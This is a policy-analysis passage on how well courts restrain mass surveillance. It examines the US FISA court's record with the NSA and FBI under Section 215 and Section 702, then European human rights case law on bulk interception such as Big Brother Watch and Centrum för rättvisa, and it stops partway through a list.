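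Some judges have gone further and counted the scan itself as a search. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit treated geofence warrants as modern general warrants because Google had to search hundreds of millions of accounts to find the few phones near the crime. The ruling in Chatrie's case doesn't settle whether the scan counts. The majority placed the search at the moment the police acquired his data, but it also refused to excuse a search for being brief and stressed that officials could pick what they wanted from an all-encompassing database. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor quoted by Jacobs, expects lawyers to use the decision to demand warrants for other mass surveillance, such as networks of street cameras.

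The philosophical objection to Posner is that he misidentifies the harm. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, has argued that a person loses freedom when somebody has the power to read her emails at will, whether or not anybody does. On this view, scanning by non-sentient software can still reduce freedom, because people control the software. Bostrom concedes a related cost, that people who believe everything is on the record may become guarded and conventional. A defender of scanning could reply that Skinner's argument applies to stored archives, and that a scanner which instantly discards everything it does not flag gives officials little power to search anyone's past messages. That is a fair reply, and a good reason to build scanners that way. But officials would still have power over future messages, since they could tell the same scanner to look for strike organisers.

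The important decision for capture is therefore what the scanner looks for. If the scan is not legally a search, the agency can change the target without anyone's approval. If it is a search, the state may still be able to run it, because American law allows some searches without individual suspicion. Scholars have long disagreed about how far to take this. According to a note in Bar-Gill and Friedman's *Taking Warrants Seriously* (2012), Akhil Amar would replace the preference for warrants with a general test of reasonableness, while Carol Steiker defends warrants as a "triumph of rules over standards".

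*City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) would be a useful precedent for a court applying the reasonableness test to a monitoring system. The Supreme Court struck down roadblocks where police stopped cars to look for drugs without suspecting any particular driver, because the roadblocks' main purpose was ordinary crime control. But it said that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. By the same reasoning, a judge could approve scanning for preparations for mass killing and reject scanning for drug dealers. The Court did not decide whether police at a roadblock with a lawful main purpose may also look for drugs, and a monitoring system's mission would most likely begin to expand through secondary searches of this kind.

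## How well has the FISA court restrained US security agencies?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) has supervised secret surveillance in the United States for nearly half a century. Its record is the best American evidence on whether judges can control a monitoring system that the public cannot see. The court has made the agencies change or stop several unlawful practices, but it nearly always learned of them from the agencies themselves or from government auditors. It also approved the mass collection of phone records for nine years, which other judges later found illegal.

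### A court that hears one side

For decades, presidents wiretapped in the name of national security without a judge's approval. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant for such wiretaps on domestic groups, but it left open what the rule should be for foreign powers and their agents. After the Church Committee's findings, Congress settled that question with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a court to oversee and authorise surveillance under the act (CNN, *Spy Court Fast Facts*, 2026).

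The Chief Justice picks the court's 11 judges from sitting federal trial judges. They serve for up to seven years and mostly take turns, a week at a time, in a secure courtroom in Washington. Three other judges form a court of review, which hears appeals. It did not sit until 2002, because the government was normally the only party and had almost never lost.

A Justice Department lawyer presents each application, and an FBI agent or another official swears to the facts. Nobody represents the target, who normally learns of the surveillance only if the government uses the results in court. Even then, judges have almost never let defence lawyers read the application. The police also apply for ordinary warrants in the suspect's absence, but a defence lawyer can usually challenge the sworn statement afterwards. An official who misleads the FISA court is much less likely to face such a challenge.

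Congress changed the one-sided hearing a little in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents about the agency's programmes. The USA FREEDOM Act told the court to appoint an outside adviser, or amicus curiae, when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge thinks it inappropriate. Since 2024 an adviser has had to take part in every yearly review of Section 702, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). (The board's staff wrote that report, and the board had too few members to vote on it.)

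Advisers can change the court's decisions. One warned that checking foreign travellers against Section 702 data could expose the names of Americans they knew, and the court limited what the NSA may pass on. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends the programme and suggests that these limits go too far when the files link a traveller to an American drug smuggler. But advisers must rely on the government's account of the facts, and they rarely take part when the FBI applies to monitor a single person.

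### Approving a person and approving a programme

The court does two different jobs. One is to rule on FBI applications for individual orders to monitor people inside the United States. The FBI must show probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power, such as a spy or a member of a foreign terrorist group, and it may not rely solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. An order against an American lasts at most 90 days before the FBI has to apply again.

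Under Section 702 the judge sees no evidence about particular targets. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court certifications on broad subjects, currently counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. They also submit written procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and running queries. The judge reviews the procedures and the agencies' compliance record, and decides whether the programme satisfies the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Analysts then choose the targets themselves, about 292,000 in 2024 by the government's count. *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026) reports that the court issued three Section 702 orders in the 2025 reporting period.

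The judge acts more like a regulator here than like a magistrate reading a warrant application. A system that scanned a whole population for plotters would need the same kind of approval. The yearly approval can outlast the law that authorizes it. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting because a certification stays in force until it expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

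### What the approval rate shows

Between 1979 and 2012 the court denied 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, according to the Justice Department's yearly letters to Congress. Critics often cite these figures as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has published its own annual figures since the 2015 reforms. These show more resistance from the court, mainly because they also count proposed applications that the government changed or withdrew after the court objected.

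| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 |

The court refused outright only 0.5 per cent of applications in 2016 and 2.3 per cent in 2018. But it changed or refused at least part of 21 per cent in 2016, 29 per cent in 2017 and 25 per cent in 2018.

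These figures partly reflect a review that takes place before the government submits its final application. The government usually sends the court a draft about a week ahead. The court's lawyers read it, ask questions and pass on the judge's concerns, and the government can then add evidence, narrow the request or drop it. Judge Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that 24.4 per cent of applications in a three-month sample had changed substantively after this review. He also pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at an even higher rate.

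The approval rate alone proves little, as with the police warrants in Utah. The agencies may bring only sound cases, or they may have learned to write applications that judges accept. A modification may also be trivial. A better test is whether the court noticed when something was wrong with a case.

### Bulk phone records

In May 2006 the court ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of practically all their customers' calls. The records included the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records without a court order since shortly after the September 11 attacks.

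The legal basis was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant because they included terrorists' calls, which analysts could not find without the whole set. The argument for monitoring a whole population to find a few plotters has the same form.

The court accepted it but limited the queries. An analyst could search only with a number that the NSA reasonably suspected, on facts it could state, of being linked to a terrorist group. The search could then extend to the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated in 2014 that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

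At least 14 judges renewed the order, more than 30 times in all. No judge published a full explanation of why the statute allowed the order until August 2013, after Snowden's leak had made the programme public. In that opinion, the judge noted that no company receiving such an order had ever challenged it.

People outside the court could sue once they knew about the programme. Two trial judges who heard both sides in late 2013 reached opposite conclusions. In May 2015 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. The judges reasoned that if every call record in the country counts as relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. Congress voted a few weeks later to end the bulk collection after a six-month transition.

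During the transition, the government asked the FISA court to let the collection continue. The judge agreed, saying that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind him and that he disagreed with its analysis. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit also found that the programme had been illegal. The oversight board had said in 2014 that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

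For seven years, the FISA court's judges heard from no one who objected when they decided whether the government could collect almost everybody's phone records. The FISA judges were not obviously incompetent, since one of the trial judges agreed with them after a full argument.

### The compliance orders of 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking the query rule since the phone-records program began. Every day the agency compared new phone records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 (11 per cent) had met the standard of suspicion. The NSA's earlier reports to the court had described the list wrongly.

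Judge Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". In March 2009 he barred the agency from searching the phone records without the court's approval of each number, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. He lifted the restriction that September, after the agency had reviewed the whole system. The NSA said the violations happened because nobody there had fully understood how all the parts worked together.

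This is one of the court's strongest interventions, and it came soon after the judge learned the facts. But the breach had lasted more than two and a half years, and no judge had noticed it from the agency's reports.

### The 2011 ruling

In May 2011 the government told the court about another problem, this time with Section 702. Besides getting messages from companies such as Google, the NSA takes some from the cables that carry internet traffic. Its equipment could not always separate the messages on those cables, so it sometimes collected a whole bundle, such as a page of somebody's inbox, because one item in it mentioned a target.

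After Judge John Bates pressed the NSA for numbers, its analysts reviewed a random sample of 50,440 items by hand. From this he found that the agency might be acquiring as many as 56,000 entirely domestic messages a year. That was a tiny share of the roughly 250 million communications it collected annually under Section 702, but under the law the programme is not meant to collect any domestic messages.

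In October 2011 Judge John Bates of the FISA court ruled that the NSA's procedures for upstream collection, which gathers communications from the internet backbone, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme. The NSA rewrote its procedures to separate the bundles of messages most likely to contain domestic communications and to keep them for less time, and Bates approved the new version in November.

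Judge Bates did not rely only on the agency's assurances, because he could ask for a measurement based on a sample. But he did not know what to measure until the agency revealed the problem.

Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that only mentioned a target, such as an email between two other people that contained the target's address. In October 2016 the government reported that analysts had broken the rules by searching this material for information about Americans, and the court blamed the late disclosure on an institutional "lack of candor". The NSA stopped this collection while the court was reviewing it, and Congress banned it in 2024.

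The court has also ruled against the government on who must help with surveillance. In 2022 it held that one company did not have to hand over data because it did not fit the statute's definition of a communications provider. The court of review upheld the ruling in 2023, but Congress widened the definition in 2024, so the restraint lasted about two years.

### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page had been a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russian intelligence. In October 2016 it obtained an individual order to monitor him, which it later renewed three times. A different judge approved each of the four orders.

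In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The FBI had relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for a firm that Trump's political opponents were paying, but did not tell the court about information that cast doubt on them. It also left out that Page had been an approved CIA contact for some years, which made some of his Russian contacts look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email to hide this later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

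The Justice Department later conceded that two of the four orders were invalid, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026). The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the order. But he did not find the agents' explanations satisfactory, so the case is still politically disputed.

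A judge could not have known from the applications alone that they were incomplete. Finding the omissions required comparing the applications with the FBI's files, and Page's lawyers could not do that because neither he nor they knew about the orders.

The inspector general then reviewed 29 other applications to monitor Americans to see whether the problem was wider. The FBI requires a supporting file for each factual statement in an application. It could not find the files for four applications, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) overstated this by reporting errors in all 29. The inspector general's final report in 2021 listed more than 400 breaches of the file rules. The Justice Department told the court that very few of the errors were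 material and that none invalidated an order.

Both findings may be right. Most of the mistakes were things like wrong dates or missing documents, and the Page applications were probably much worse than average. However, the court had approved all 29 applications without knowing about the problems in the files behind them. The government had already admitted to errors in about 75 applications in 2000, and the FBI adopted the file rules in 2001 in response.

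After the Page report, the court demanded a reform plan, appointed an outside adviser to assess it, and temporarily barred the officials under investigation from presenting applications. It did not appoint anyone to audit the files independently.

### Searching for Americans' messages

The agencies may query Section 702 data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. A query is lawful only if the searcher is looking for foreign intelligence, tailors the search to find it and has specific facts suggesting that the data contains it. The FBI has caused most of the problems with these queries. It receives data on only a small share of targets (3.67 per cent in 2024, or about 10,700 people), but it also investigates crimes at home, so its agents have more reasons to look up Americans.

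For several years reviewers found no significant problems. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper queries, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many came from "batch jobs", in which one action runs a long list of search terms. In March 2017, against its lawyers' advice, the FBI ran queries on more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its buildings and systems. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as it was applying them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

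The improper searches continued. The most cited figure, about 278,000 improper FBI searches, comes from an April 2022 court opinion that the government released in May 2023. The FBI had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for some 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. An analyst had suspected foreign influence on that campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms.

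Some press accounts in 2026 linked the figure of 278,000 improper searches to the newest ruling, which is still secret, but those searches took place years before the current rules. For example, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) gives the number and then describes the March 2026 ruling as the one it came from.

In the 2022 opinion the court approved the programme for another year, but warned that it might have to cut the number of FBI staff with access to the data if the violations continued. By then it had known about the problem for at least four years without taking that step.

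The oversight board concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the government may not target Americans or deliberately collect purely domestic messages. This conclusion is less reassuring about queries, because officials searched the collected data for protesters and donors without prior approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

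### The 2024 reforms and the query counts

Much of the improvement began with a software change. Until summer 2021, the FBI's search system included Section 702 data unless agents remembered to exclude it, and from then on they had to opt in. In the year to November 2021, the FBI ran nearly 3 million queries for Americans, more than half of them in batches connected with foreign hacking. The next year it ran 119,383.

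Congress made several of the FBI's own fixes compulsory in April 2024 and added others. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve every query for an American beforehand, and the searcher must write down the reasons. A query about an elected official, a candidate, a political organisation or the media needs the deputy director's approval, and political appointees may not take part in approving certain sensitive queries. The Justice Department must audit, within 180 days, every query that the FBI identifies as being for an American. The law also bans queries made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

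The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff give these counts of the search terms that the agencies used or approved. The second column covers the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.

| Year | FBI | Other three agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI counts each distinct search term once in its figures, so totals that include repeated searches are higher. This is probably why some articles report more than 200,000 searches for 2022.

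The 94 per cent fall over three years may not be due only to agents making fewer improper searches. Officials told the board's staff that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment might also be deterring agents from justified ones. Anecdotal evidence suggested that some agents read through the data by hand instead of running a query. If so, part of the fall reflects a change of method, and reading by hand could expose more of an American's messages than a query would.

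FBI queries about sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The counts of sensitive queries and total queries may not be directly comparable, but if they are, the sensitive share grew from about 4 per cent to about 11 per cent. The rise could reflect better labelling, more threats against public figures, or growing interest in political opponents. The published data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, although the number of sensitive queries is the most important figure for detecting capture.

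The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the widespread improper querying of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. But it had reviewed only one year and relied on the department's lawyers to judge each query, and it would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head had resigned as the FBI prepared to merge the office into another division. The inspector general also asked to interview Dan Bongino, a former political commentator who became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, about his part in approving sensitive queries. Bongino declined, and the inspector general did not pursue the interview because his tenure overlapped so little with the review.

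According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI also considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve certain queries. It set the idea aside after reading a draft of the report but kept the option open.

### "Over 99 per cent compliant"

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that the FBI's queries were "over 99 percent compliant" according to the FISA court itself (Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). He probably meant the court's opinion of March 2025, which reported that 99.1 per cent of the queries reviewed by Justice Department lawyers met the legal standard. That sample covered 17 of the FBI's field divisions. The inspector general reported that, of all audited queries about Americans in the year after the reforms, 98.66 per cent were fully compliant and 99.3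 per cent met the legal standard if clerical faults are ignored. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 per cent.

The claim is therefore close to accurate for the searches that the FBI recorded as queries. At the 2025 volume, a failure rate of 1.34 per cent would mean about 100 faulty searches a year. Critics reply that the FBI left some searches out of the record.

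The FBI's main search system lets an agent who is looking at a foreign target's messages list the people who wrote to the target and filter for one person's messages. Filtering for an American gives much the same result as a query for that American, but the FBI did not treat it as a query. Nobody approved these searches in advance, recorded a reason for them or audited them, and they were left out of the yearly count of queries.

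Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem around August 2024. The department told the court in February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off in March, later restoring it with changes the department had approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian news agency's summary of *Wired* reporting.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, argues in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) that most filter searches would probably have been lawful anyway, because agents were narrowing results that a proper search had produced. He concedes that nobody has the data to check. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that the searches were clearly queries under the statute and that the FBI chose not to count them. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, points out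 that an audit of every query can cover only the queries the FBI logs and hands over.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The court considered the filters again when it renewed its approval of Section 702 on 17 March 2026. The opinion is secret, and public knowledge of it comes from news reports and members of Congress who have read it. The court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as searching for that person, so the query rules apply. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected that analysts were reaching Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The court still authorised another year of collection.

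The Brennan Center for Justice infers from the press reports that the FBI had been using a second filter, similar to the one it had shut down, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly also have such tools. If this is right, the 2025 counts for all three agencies are too low by an unknown amount. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who read the opinion, said it raised serious concerns about how the FBI was applying the law.

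The law gave the government until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that in April Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had agreed to support a short extension of Section 702 after the committee's leaders promised to press for the opinion's release within 15 days. The government did not release it then or in September. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, and no result is public.

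The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued for the release of the opinion on 24 November 2026, when it was 72 days overdue. No release had been reported by the end of November. The government had issued the fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure on 25 March, eight days after the ruling. According to *Wired*, none of the seven fact sheets on Section 702 that the government issued in March mentioned the court's findings.

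### Should a judge approve searches for Americans?

Critics of Section 702 want the FBI to get a warrant, or an equivalent court order, before it searches the data for an American. An amendment to require this failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie. The question is open again because the administration wants Congress to restore Section 702 before a new Democratic majority, which might add such a rule, takes over in January 2027 (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026).

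The constitutional argument for a warrant is that searching collected messages is a separate intrusion from collecting them. Three federal appeals courts have accepted that the government may collect an American's messages without a warrant while lawfully monitoring a foreigner. But in 2019 one of them, the Second Circuit, held that later searches of those messages need their own justification under the Fourth Amendment. The police had arrested the defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, in 2011 for trying to support a terrorist group. When the case returned to the trial court, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the warrantless searches had violated the Constitution, in a decision unsealed in January 2025 (Common Dreams, *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*). She still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

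Supporters of a warrant also cite the risk of political abuse. More than two dozen civil society groups wrote to congressional leaders in November 2026 that officials had used Section 702 to spy on left- and right-wing protesters, members of Congress and journalists, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They added that nobody in Congress knows who will hold the White House in the years ahead. Under the present rules, everyone who approves or audits a query works for the executive branch.

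The agencies answer that a warrant would slow urgent investigations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff say they learned of several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023 that the government averted partly through searches for information about Americans. Agents often run these searches to find out whether there is anything to investigate, before they have enough evidence to show probable cause. Many searches also concern victims, since a "U.S. person" in these statistics can be a company or a power plant that foreign hackers have attacked.

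The objection about speed is the weaker one. Warrant laws usually have emergency exceptions, and a company under attack can consent to the search. The number of searches is also manageable now. The FBI used 7,413 search terms in 2025, or about 20 a day. That yearly total is four to six times the number of applications the court handled in each year from 2016 to 2018, so the court would need more judges or a shorter procedure. It has done similar work before, approving phone numbers one by one for six months in 2009 and again from 2014 until the bulk programme ended.

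The standard of proof is a more serious difficulty. If judges demanded probable cause, the FBI would lose many of its early searches, some of which are useful. In 2023 the oversight board's majority proposed a compromise in which a judge would approve each search before agents read the results. The judge would normally ask only whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but would require probable cause when agents were seeking evidence of a crime. A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would require approval by FBI lawyers rather than judges, along with monthly reviews by the director of national intelligence's office and criminal penalties for deliberate violations, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Senate declined to take it up.

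The board's compromise would provide most of a full warrant's protection against capture, because an official who wanted a rival's messages would have to justify the search to someone the president cannot dismiss. But the rule would apply only to what the law counts as a query, so the definition would also have to include filters like the FBI's.

### How the court found out

The main episodes since 2006 can be compared by how long each problem lasted before the court learned of it and who told the court.

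| Problem | When it began | When the court learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list for phone records | 2006 | January 2009 | Justice Department and NSA |
| Bundles containing domestic messages | by 2008 | May 2011 | NSA and Justice Department |
| Errors in the Carter Page applications | October 2016 | in full, December 2019 | Inspector general |
| FBI filter searches | not public | February 2025 | Justice Department |

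In the three cases with a known start, the delay was about three years. That is too long for a power someone might use in an election campaign, but much shorter than the 15 years of COINTELPRO or the nearly 30 of Shamrock. The comparison makes the court look somewhat better than it should, because the table can't include abuse that is still secret.

None of these discoveries began with a judge. The court has a small legal staff and no investigators. Its rules instead require the government to report any violation promptly, and government lawyers have often done so even when it embarrassed them. Officials may report violations because they expect a judge to react, so self-reporting can be a sign that the court is working. Self-reporting works less well when officials disagree about what counts as a violation or are slow to tell each other about one. According to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights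 Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), the inspector general found in 2022 that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions, and that poor communication between the two agencies substantially delayed reports of violations to the court.

The court also accepted the legal theory behind the bulk phone records programme for as long as the programme lasted, although that was a question of law and did not depend on the breaches that the NSA had failed to report. The court lacked someone to argue against the theory. The 2015 change addresses this, and it may be the most useful reform in the court's history, because a judge can evaluate a legal theory much better when somebody argues against it.

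An outside adviser cannot discover that the FBI has left something out of a sworn statement, or that analysts are using a tool nobody has mentioned. The court depends on the Justice Department's National Security Division to find such problems. The division's lawyers audit the FBI's queries and also argue the government's side before the court. They answer to the attorney general, whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

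## What does European human rights law require of bulk interception?

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg allows bulk interception if the state has enough safeguards. The court covers the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and anyone who has tried the courts at home can apply to it. Unlike the FISA court, it is international, and no single government can dismiss its judges. The European Union's separate court in Luxembourg is stricter about the records that phone and internet companies keep. Both courts have changed national law, but mostly in countries where political capture seemed least likely.

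### Lawfulness and necessity

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime.

Surveillance is lawful only if it is based on a statute that people can find and use to learn when officials may exercise the power, although nobody has a right to be warned that an agency is about to tap their phone. It is necessary only if the intrusion is proportionate, and the European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide discretion on national security. In surveillance cases the court combines the two tests and considers whether the law contains adequate safeguards against abuse. It therefore focuses mostly on procedure and rarely examines whether the surveillance is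 effective.

Fear of capture has shaped these cases from the beginning. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Mass surveillance* summarises an early German case in which the judges accepted secret surveillance but described such powers as typical of a police state and tolerable only where strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions. In 2021 the court repeated that a state could destroy democracy "under the cloak of defending" it.

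The court also lets people complain about secret surveillance without proving that anyone watched them, if the law could affect them and they have no effective domestic remedy. American courts are stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared Section 702 surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that it was certain to affect them.

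### Six safeguards designed for wiretaps

In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), a journalist and another resident of Uruguay challenged Germany's "strategic monitoring", in which the foreign intelligence service scanned international calls for catchwords. The court rejected the complaint, and in doing so it set out six things that a surveillance law must state:

- the kinds of offence that can justify interception
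- the categories of people whose communications officials may intercept
- a time limit
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material
- the precautions for sharing it
- the circumstances in which officials must erase it.

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a St Petersburg publisher complained that Russian law made phone companies install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. The court applied the same six safeguards to national security cases. It also looked at who supervised the surveillance, whether people learned of it afterwards and what they could do about it. Russian law required a judge's approval, but officers never had to show it to the phone company, so they could easily tap a phone without asking a judge. A warrant requirement gives little protection against capture if the agency has direct access to calls.

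The safeguards came from criminal cases, and the first two, on offences and categories of people, depend on there being a suspect. The court addressed this problem directly in May 2021, when it decided two bulk interception cases on the same day.

### The 2021 test

The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, heard both cases. *Big Brother Watch* followed Edward Snowden's leaks about British interception. The other case arose from a 2008 complaint about Swedish law by Centrum för rättvisa, a foundation that litigates for individual rights.

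In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception does not in itself violate Article 8. It reasoned that a requirement of reasonable suspicion fits such a system poorly, because the agency is looking for threats it does not yet know about. The court kept the four of its six existing safeguards that do not assume a suspect. It replaced the other two with requirements for clear grounds for interception and a clear account of whose messages it might reach. It also required end-to-end safeguards, from independent authorisation through supervision to review after the event.

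The safeguards must grow stronger through the court's four stages of interception:

- When equipment copies traffic from a cable and quickly discards most of it, the intrusion is slight. Even here, a body independent of the government must approve the operation first, knowing its purpose and which cables it will affect. That body need not be a court.
- When the agency applies selectors, it may begin to single people out. The approval must therefore name at least the categories of selector. If a selector points to an identifiable person, the analyst must justify it in writing and somebody else must check the reasons beforehand.
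- When an analyst reads the results, the need for protection is close to its highest. The agency must keep detailed records, and an independent supervisor must be able to judge whether the reading was proportionate.
- When the agency passes on a report, it may lose control of the information altogether. If the report goes abroad, the law must say when this is permissible, and the agency must make sure that the recipient can keep the material safe.

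Anyone who suspects interception must also have a remedy. The court does not require agencies to notify people, because a secrecy exception would usually make that duty meaningless. It prefers an independent body that hears complaints without requiring proof of interception and gives binding decisions with reasons.

The rule that matters most to an opposition politician covers selectors that point to a person. The court lets an analyst's colleague in the same agency check these selectors, but an agency head who wants a rival's email controls both of them. Journalists get better protection, because a judge or another independent body must approve search terms connected with them. One judge asked in his separate opinion why the same could not apply to "the common mortal". The court made no special rule for politicians. Under British law, the prime minister must normally approve the interception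 of a member of parliament's messages, in addition to the usual approvals. This does little to protect the opposition, because a prime minister may want to read its messages.

The European Court of Human Rights now judges a bulk interception system by whether the law clearly defines eight matters. Most of the examples come from Sweden, whose system met more of these requirements than Britain's.

1. The grounds for interception. Swedish law lists eight purposes, including surveying the spread of weapons of mass destruction.
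2. The circumstances in which the state may intercept an individual's communications. The Swedish agency may take cable traffic only if it crosses the border, so an email between two people in Stockholm is off limits.
3. The procedure for authorisation. The agency must apply to a special court, naming the cables and the selectors or categories of selector it wants to use.
4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material. When an analyst searches a database of personal data, the log shows her name, the time, the selectors and her reason.
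5. The precautions for sharing. Before sending a file to a foreign service, an agency should consider whether it exposes somebody's private life for little benefit.
6. The limits on duration and storage, and the rules for destruction. A Swedish permit lasts at most six months before the special court must look again, and the agency may keep unprocessed personal data for up to a year.
7. Supervision by an independent authority with power to act. Swedish inspectors can examine selectors and order the agency to stop collecting.
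8. Independent review after the event. Someone who suspects interception can go to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which publishes legal rulings.

The list is a framework for an overall judgement. A state with broad grounds for interception can still pass if its other safeguards are strong, so it is hard to predict from the list alone whether a given system will pass.

### Three defects in each country

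Under a British law of 2000, a minister alone issued bulk interception warrants. Applications did not have to name categories of selector, so nobody considered those categories when the warrant was issued. Analysts had to justify every selector by choosing a reason from a drop-down menu and adding an explanation, but selectors linked to an identifiable person needed no separate prior approval. The European Court of Human Rights also criticised the certificates that limited what they could read, because descriptions such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism" hardly restricted analysts.

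The judges praised the British commissioner who inspected the system and the tribunal that heard complaints, but held that good review could not make up for the missing controls at the start. This matters to designers of monitoring systems because governments often offer inspection as a substitute for prior authorisation, as France did when it intervened in the Swedish case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the bulk system, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). It voted 12 to 5 to accept Britain's rules for requesting intelligence from foreign agencies.

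By then Britain had already replaced the law in question with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*), which the government said provided greater oversight (Euronews, 2021). A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must now approve a minister's bulk warrant, which corrects the most serious defect. The warrant must also list the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. To select the messages of someone known to be in Britain, an agency normally needs a further warrant with a judge's approval. People abroad have less protection, because the agency makes most choices of selector itself, subject to later inspection. In 2023 the government added a requirement for independent approval to select confidential journalistic material.

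Sweden's system was stronger at the start of the interception process. A Foreign Intelligence Court approves each mission, and a lawyer who represents the public's interest in privacy normally attends. Only an inspectorate can connect the signals agency to a cable, and it first compares the request with the permit. An agency head who wanted to exceed a permit would therefore need another institution's help.

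The court still found a violation, by 15 votes to 2, because Swedish law lacked three things:

- a clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contains no personal data
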